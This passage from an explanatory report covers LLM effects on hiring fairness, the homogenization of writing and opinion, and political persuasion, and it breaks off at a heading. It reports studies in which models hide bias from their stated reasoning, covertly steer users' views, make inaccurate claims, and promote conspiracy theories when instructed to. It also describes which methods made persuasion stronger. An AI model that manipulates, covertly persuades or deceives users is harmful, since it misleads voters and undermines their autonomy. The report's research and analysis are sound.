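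A human reviewer who sees one application at a time is also unlikely to notice bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Reviewers may accept the recommendation, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers, and they have biases of their own. In a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, cited by Keita and colleagues, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, the same as the gap in GPT-3.5's decisions. Review is more likely to work if someone compares selection rates across many applications and has the authority to stop using the model.

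### When fairness criteria conflict

Paired résumés make fairness easy to define because the candidates are equally qualified. Real groups of applicants may differ in qualifications, often because of earlier unequal treatment, and reasonable definitions of fairness then conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would do a job well, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. A model that passes 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the others in both groups would pass 50 applicants from group A and 38 from group B, so its error rates would be equal but its overall pass rates would not.

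| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates who pass | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Other candidates who pass | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Good candidates among those who pass | 80% | 63% |

The model is fair in the sense that it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. But its selection-rate ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, and a pass is a less reliable sign of quality in group B. The share of good candidates among those who pass is

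pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of good candidates in the group, t is the share of them who pass, and f is the share of the others who pass. If p differs between groups while t and f are the same, the result must differ too, unless the model never passes an unsuitable candidate or passes no good ones. Even a model that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The employer could equalize the selection rates by using a lower cutoff for group B, but then it would treat equally qualified people differently.

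The same conflict arises in American law. In 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's employee selection guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. The guidelines did, however, let an employer keep a procedure with an adverse impact if it had validated the procedure as a measure of job performance and had looked for an equally good one with less impact. The EEOC has since approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

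## Growing sameness in writing and opinion

Help from an LLM can improve every text in a group while reducing the variety among them, an effect researchers call homogenization. Suppose 30 students each ask a chatbot for an opening to an essay about time. Each may get a better opening than they would have written alone, but if 25 of them compare time to a river, the class has fewer ideas than it would have had without the chatbot. Students who see only their own essays can't notice this.

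### Why the answers converge

People have always borrowed ideas, but from different friends, teachers and books. Hundreds of millions of people now ask the same few models, and everyone who asks a model the same question gets an answer drawn from the same probability distribution.

Post-training can narrow that distribution by amplifying a mild preference among raters, as it does with sycophancy. Suppose 40% of a model's metaphors about time compare it to a river, and raters prefer a river to any other comparison 60% of the time. The idealized training that Shapira and colleagues studied can then raise the share of rivers to 69%. Direct evidence is more limited. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, made models' words more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied.

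Switching to another company's model may not add much variety, because different models often give similar answers. They may have learned from overlapping text or from each other's output, but companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to check.

### Average similarity and its flaws

The usual measure of sameness is the average similarity over all pairs of texts. For n texts it is

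S = 2/(n(n − 1)) × (sum of the similarities of all pairs)

A simple way to score the similarity of two four-word texts is to divide the number of words they share by four. Among "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "hours flow like water", the first two texts share three words and score 0.75. The other two pairs share none and score 0, so the average over the three pairs is S = 2/(3 × 2) × 0.75 = 0.25. This score ignores ideas, so it rates the first and third texts as unrelated even though both compare time to flowing water.

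Most studies instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that related meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors, and it is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Embeddings can register "river" and "flowing water" as related, but wording, topic and length still affect the result. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one embedding model, average similarity was 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150. By this measure, a forum's comments would therefore seem to be growing more alike if its members only started writing longer ones.

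### Better stories that were more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this trade-off, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

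Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase is roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range in similarity scores among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using the tool but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

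Liu and Shu re-tested the one-idea result with three other embedding models and found an effect of 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations across them. The assisted stories were also 10–17% longer. After controlling for length, the effect in the most questionable of the three models shrank to 0.21 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect is probably real but modest, and the evidence comes from very short stories and a single older language model.

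### "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations 50 times. The average similarity among a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

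Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for these numbers because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of such pairs using the original answers from 43 of the models. Pairs of answers to the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

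The study's most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a simplified chart, the answers formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original answers, 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many rarer comparisons. The description of two groups was wrong, but it also understated how many answers used the same image. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is an unusually strong example of sameness.

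Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers to the same requests. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers, and people might also choose the river, which is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online writers but discarded it because they suspected an LLM had written most of the submissions.

### Essays, podcasts and grant proposals

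LLMs can also make writing more alike when people use them only to edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how students and LLMs revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and an expert had commented on each. The students' revisions changed the essays slightly and in different directions. Revisions by three companies' models changed them more, and all in much the same direction.

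In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy users of the LLM wrote nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The trial randomized access to the LLM but not how heavily people used it, so people without a firm opinion may simply have relied on it more.

Unscripted speech is a useful check because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have since extended, analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes. It estimated how often speakers would have used a word without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", a word that early ChatGPT models used often, rose to about 44% above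 that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. An experiment with 496 people supports a causal link. After a picture game in which a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", people describing new pictures used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. However, adopting a chatbot's words is weak evidence of adopting its ideas, and a new word can even add variety to someone's speech.

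*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far US research proposals and awards differed in meaning from work that the same agency had funded the year before. The data covered 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Awards with high LLM use (the 75th percentile) were less distinctive than those with low use (the 25th percentile), by about 5 percentile points at the National Science Foundation and 4 at the National Institutes of Health.

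That comparison is within each investigator's own work, so the result does not merely reflect less original scientists using LLMs more. Rewording does not explain it either, since having an LLM rewrite abstracts barely changed their scores. But scientists may use LLMs mostly for their safer or more hurried proposals, which would produce the same pattern.

The results for science as a whole conflict. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%, according to The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system*. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and more often cited. Both can be true, because papers can each be original and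 still concentrate in the fields with the most data. The 2024 study also covers several generations of AI tools, so its result is not specific to LLMs.

Online discussion shows no clear effect. An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit grew more alike, relative to liberals', after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and still found 81% of the difference. Once they corrected for length, no significant difference remained. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, longer answers fully explained an apparent convergence on technical sites.

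### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

A writing assistant can affect what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw continuations suggested by GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

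The suggestions shifted the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had worked with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

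Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Autocomplete suggestions in favor of testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a list of the same arguments did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

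The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking, and recorded opinions weeks in advance. Some participants received a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

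*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this may happen. People who write with a model's suggestions spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time judging and elaborating on the suggested ones. They may also infer their opinion from what they have just written.

The researchers deliberately made these assistants strongly biased, so an ordinary one probably has a smaller effect, and nobody has measured how long the shift lasts. A shift in the average also doesn't necessarily reduce variety, because if everyone moved half a point in the same direction, opinions would differ as much as before. They would become more alike only if people far from the model's position moved further than people close to it.

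### Earlier media and human editing

Earlier media standardized language too. Printing helped to fix spelling and broadcasting spread standard accents, but neither ended original writing. Yakura and colleagues argue that LLMs differ because each private conversation produces new wording and a few companies control the models. The history of printing and broadcasting makes a total loss of variety unlikely, but it gives little indication of how large a partial loss might be.

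People may also tire of a model's habits. Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below its expected level in the science and technology category, as the public came to recognize the word as a sign of machine writing. Less notorious words such as "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common, so people seem to avoid mainly the words they associate with a model.

There is less evidence that users will edit out the sameness. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political issues and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. Participants changed the AI text only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. They might edit more carefully if the text mattered to them.

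Separate readers then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes, and the AI-assisted ones seemed more alike on 22. For example, the model made hesitant writers seem much more confident but hardly changed how confident writers came across. AI-assisted writers also seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Someone who reads many such texts could conclude that the public is more uniform and more opinionated than it is.

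### Ways to restore variety

A developer can make a model's choice of words more random. Jiang and colleagues tried this by setting randomness high and using min-p sampling, which discards only words that are much less probable than the most likely one. Fewer pairs of answers scored above 0.9 for similarity, but 61.2% still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety.

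They tested changes to the prompt instead, on 15 models and 12 topics. In one version, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to guess what most models would write and then do something else. With these two prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The prompts clearly made the wording more varied, but it is uncertain whether they produced more ideas. Companies could build such instructions into their products so that users would not have to think of them.

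Training on diverse preferences would address the cause more directly. Developers usually combine raters' choices into a single score, which favors whatever most people like. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent ratings for each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when raters' tastes differed. Ratings like these could teach a model that several answers are equally good, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that the study gives no evidence that any change in training reduces sameness.

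Even a remedy that works may be unpopular. Röttger and colleagues had a model write several versions of each paragraph and used reward models to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration of people's opinions by 55%, but writers preferred the AI text less often (49% of cases, down from 59%), partly because it made them seem less confident and clear. A company that adopted this method might lose customers.

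Users can partly protect their own voice by writing a full draft first. In the main experiment, the AI text changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points when the model knew only how strongly the writer agreed with a statement, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's finished paragraph. Writers still have to check the result, because even a grammar correction can reverse their meaning. One student in the collection that Abdulhai and colleagues used wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. A Claude model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

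## Political persuasion in conversation

The autocomplete experiments showed that writing assistants can shift opinions just by suggesting words. A chatbot can also argue a political case openly and answer every objection a voter raises. Arguing is not harmful in itself. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. One conversation can contain both, for example when a model backs a reasonable argument with an invented statistic.

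### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask people how much they agree with a political statement, typically on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then chats with a model that has instructions to argue for one side, and afterwards rates the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

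Without a control group, experiments would often overestimate how much a model persuades people. In many of them, the model argues against the participant's existing view. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if no one tries to persuade them, and this change can be mistaken for persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments of this kind, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby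 and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction in the United States, but the British sample was large enough to detect much smaller differences.

### What made the models more persuasive

The British experiments varied the model, its training and its instructions separately, so the gains can be compared.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
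| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same reward model method, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in OpenAI's post-training, so post-training mattered more than a tenfold increase in scale. The researchers also used post-training themselves, training a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasiveness of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level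 with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

Personalization added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, though many people have feared it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over voter data. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailored messages. Some techniques from human campaigning worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These included appealing to a person's moral values and "deep canvassing", a method based on sympathetic listening.

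Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most persuasive strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But claims tended to be less accurate when there were more of them. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasized facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

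The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a campaign would lose little persuasive power by keeping its chatbot honest.

One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

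### Voters in three elections

People may hold firmer views of a presidential candidate than of a housing policy. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, from e-mc2.gr, describes a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which Lin and colleagues tested whether language models could change support for candidates. During national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned more than 5,800 people to talk with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in the American experiment, on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is less than the roughly 10 points typical of policy issues, and a likely reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years before.

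Here too, models persuaded mainly by citing facts and evidence, which were not always accurate. Nature Asia quotes a commentary that warns of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". It also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to an actual campaign.

PsyPost describes the American effect as considerably larger than that of a typical video advertisement. However, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement and others talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about the same issue. Across three issues, the two were about equally persuasive. Comparing them within one experiment is fairer than comparing results from different studies, but this experiment tested only one model, which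 is now old.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had proven skill at persuasion. The study analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in the UK, who were not told whether they were writing to a human or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

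| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
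| The same debaters after coaching | Two further 4-hour sessions | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching sessions, 43 debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then used 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of 1 point could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This fits the earlier finding that the number of claims matters most. It also means the models did not win through special insight into people.

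Readers were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt the persuader had "lied or made things up".

A final experiment measured behavior. Canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, although they normally talk to people, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

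Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the follow-up detected no effect on donations.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people sat down to discuss politics because a researcher paid them to. A company that wanted to sway its users would have to do so while they asked about recipes and spreadsheets. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which was so clumsy that users noticed at once. A subtler attempt might go unnoticed. (Models can also lean to one side without anyone instructing them to, which is a separate problem.)

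Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested subtle persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app. Registered voters from three US states first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, and 3,160 of them were then randomly assigned to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

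| | Covert argument, eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that few people received much of the treatment. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had come across it. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% had still never seen basic income mentioned by the end.

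The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of their smaller effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the treatment worked only through those arguments, its effect on people who received one because of it was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

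Timing also makes the overt conversation look stronger. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. If 40% of the overt effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, the remaining effect would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the covert effect instead of ten.

Although this attempt at persuasion was restrained, users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

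Given the experiment's results, a hidden instruction to mention an issue occasionally is unlikely to move public opinion much within two months. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed views, so they expect smaller effects on abortion or in a prominent election. However, they tested only an instruction in a prompt, and a company could also train its model to persuade. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the influence grew over the eight weeks, but people may use a model daily for years.

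The result also does not apply to people who want political advice. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is already attentive, whereas the covert arguments did not get people's attention. Anthropic found that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Many people who bring up politics also have firm views already.

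### From one conversation to an electorate

A simple formula connects the laboratory results to a whole country:

average shift = share of voters reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

If 2% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, the average opinion moves 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. If 40% of that shift lasts until election day, 0.08 points remain. If only 14% lasts, the share Hackenburg and colleagues found in their later follow-up, about 0.03 points remain.

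A shift on an opinion scale can differ in size from the resulting change in votes. In the basic income experiment, the overt conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 12 points on a 100-point scale and changed support for the monthly payment by 21 percentage points. At the same ratio, a 10-point shift would change support by about 17 percentage points among the people who had the conversation. Across the electorate, support would change by 0.34 percentage points at first, and by 0.14 points if 40% of the effect lasts. A change of this size would decide only a very close vote, and the two sides' efforts would partly cancel out if both used chatbots.

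The main limit on political persuasion through AI conversation is the share of voters it reaches. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, less than 1%, were willing to talk politics with an AI.

### Campaign texts in 2026

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

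One supplier, Convos, builds a chatbot for each candidate from the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Voters who receive a text can reply at any time until the election. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports that the company worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had about half that many by July.

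A second firm, Vector Political, told OPB it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. By these figures, 0.5–2% of people texted have a long conversation, so the 2% in the calculation above is optimistic even for a campaign that texts every voter. The numbers come from a company that sells the service, and people who answer a campaign's text may already support its candidate.

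Republicans have embraced AI more readily than Democrats, many of whom worry about privacy, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). In April, though, much of the Republican work consisted of simulating voters' reactions and scanning social media, and AI phone calls to persuade voters were still only planned.

### "Where is all the AI persuasion?"

Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models now beat experts in text conversations, but asks why there is no sign of this outside experiments. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, someone should be winning with them. Tadepalli answers that a model can win a debate but can't make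 people listen. Simon agrees that getting attention is the hard part, but is less dismissive about cost. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

The absence of visible effects is weak evidence against small shifts in opinion. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, a shift of 0.2 points is less than 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 360,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, and ordinary polls could not detect it. Tadepalli's point does count against the idea that chatbots already sway elections on a large scale.

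In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) also doubts that today's models are more persuasive than professionals outside the laboratory. But Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include holding people's attention and building relationships with them. Linch argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that models' abilities in this broader sense are now within the human range and could soon exceed it. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, adds that such a system could persuade without deception by looking for actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the system, then giving honest reasons for them.

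These are forecasts, and the experiments cannot confirm or rule them out. The objection about attention is weakest for companion chatbots, whose users already talk to them for hours and often trust them. None of the experiments above tested a political argument made by a companion chatbot, and four weeks of familiarity with an assistant, as in the basic income experiment, is a poor guide to the effect of a year with a companion.

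### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is poor. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with a language model, but some believed it was another participant. People who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The topics were harmless, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening, so the effect may differ in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate evidence that labelling messages as AI-written does not make them less persuasive.

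Warning people that a model can have instructions to persuade them and may present information selectively works better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave this warning to some of 3,208 Americans before all of them talked to a model that argued about housing or another political issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the results in points. It did not significantly lower people's trust in AI in general. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The 48% may be too low, because the change in the unwarned group includes some ordinary drift toward the middle.

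This seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings had no effect. Perhaps people in a debate can see which statements to distrust, while people who accept a suggested phrase hardly notice that anyone has made an argument. Either way, a campaign or company that wants to persuade covertly has no reason to show a warning, so the law or a messaging platform would have to require one.

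### Correcting false beliefs, and spreading them

Persuasive models can also help people give up false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conversations can also increase belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it.

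| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually ignored instructions to promote a theory and argued against it, so belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Under those instructions, it made false claims 3.6% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Safeguards against promoting the theories are therefore possible, but the other companies' models lacked them.

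When a model explained right after the conversation which claims had been false, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Outside an experiment, however, nobody arranges an immediate correction, and the people who most need one may not want it. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which showed that debunking the theory changed what they were willing to share much more than promoting it did.

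When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, it remained almost as effective at debunking conspiracy theories but became about two thirds less effective at promoting them. This makes accuracy requirements the most promising safeguard against false beliefs. They are less useful in ordinary politics, where a model can mislead people using only true statements. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o still persuaded some people of the conspiracy theories. Its claims would have needed little correction when checked one by one, but it emphasized suggestive facts and left out context, which partly explains why it was persuasive.

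### Limits on training, and outside checks

Because post-training affects persuasiveness so much, developers could refuse to train models to change minds, or refuse to sell such models to campaigns. This would restrain the big companies, but it might achieve little overall. Anyone with a modest budget and records of which conversations changed people's minds can give similar training to a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of its transcripts from the expert contest partly for this reason.

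Messaging services could instead limit the length and speed of automated replies. In the expert contest, such limits removed about 4 points of the AI's effect. They would be easy to enforce on a campaign's text messages, but nobody has tried them as a policy, and limiting an ordinary chatbot to 50-word answers would make it less useful for other tasks.

Covert persuasion by a large company may be easier to detect than to prevent. Velez and colleagues point out that a model can persuade only through what it writes, so outsiders can send it the same questions every week and look for a sudden change in its answers. A model that favored one party on many issues would give them more chances to notice than one that promoted a single policy. The method is less suited to private campaign chatbots, which outsiders may be unable to question before the election is over.

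## Political slant, wrong election information and censored answers

A chatbot can mislead voters even when nobody has told it to persuade them. It may give one side's arguments on gun control more space than the other's, or give a voter the mail ballot deadline from the last election. A Chinese model may refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A voter can check a deadline on an official website, but people can detect a slant only by comparing many answers. A reader who has never heard of the killings may not notice that anything is missing.

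### Where these faults come from

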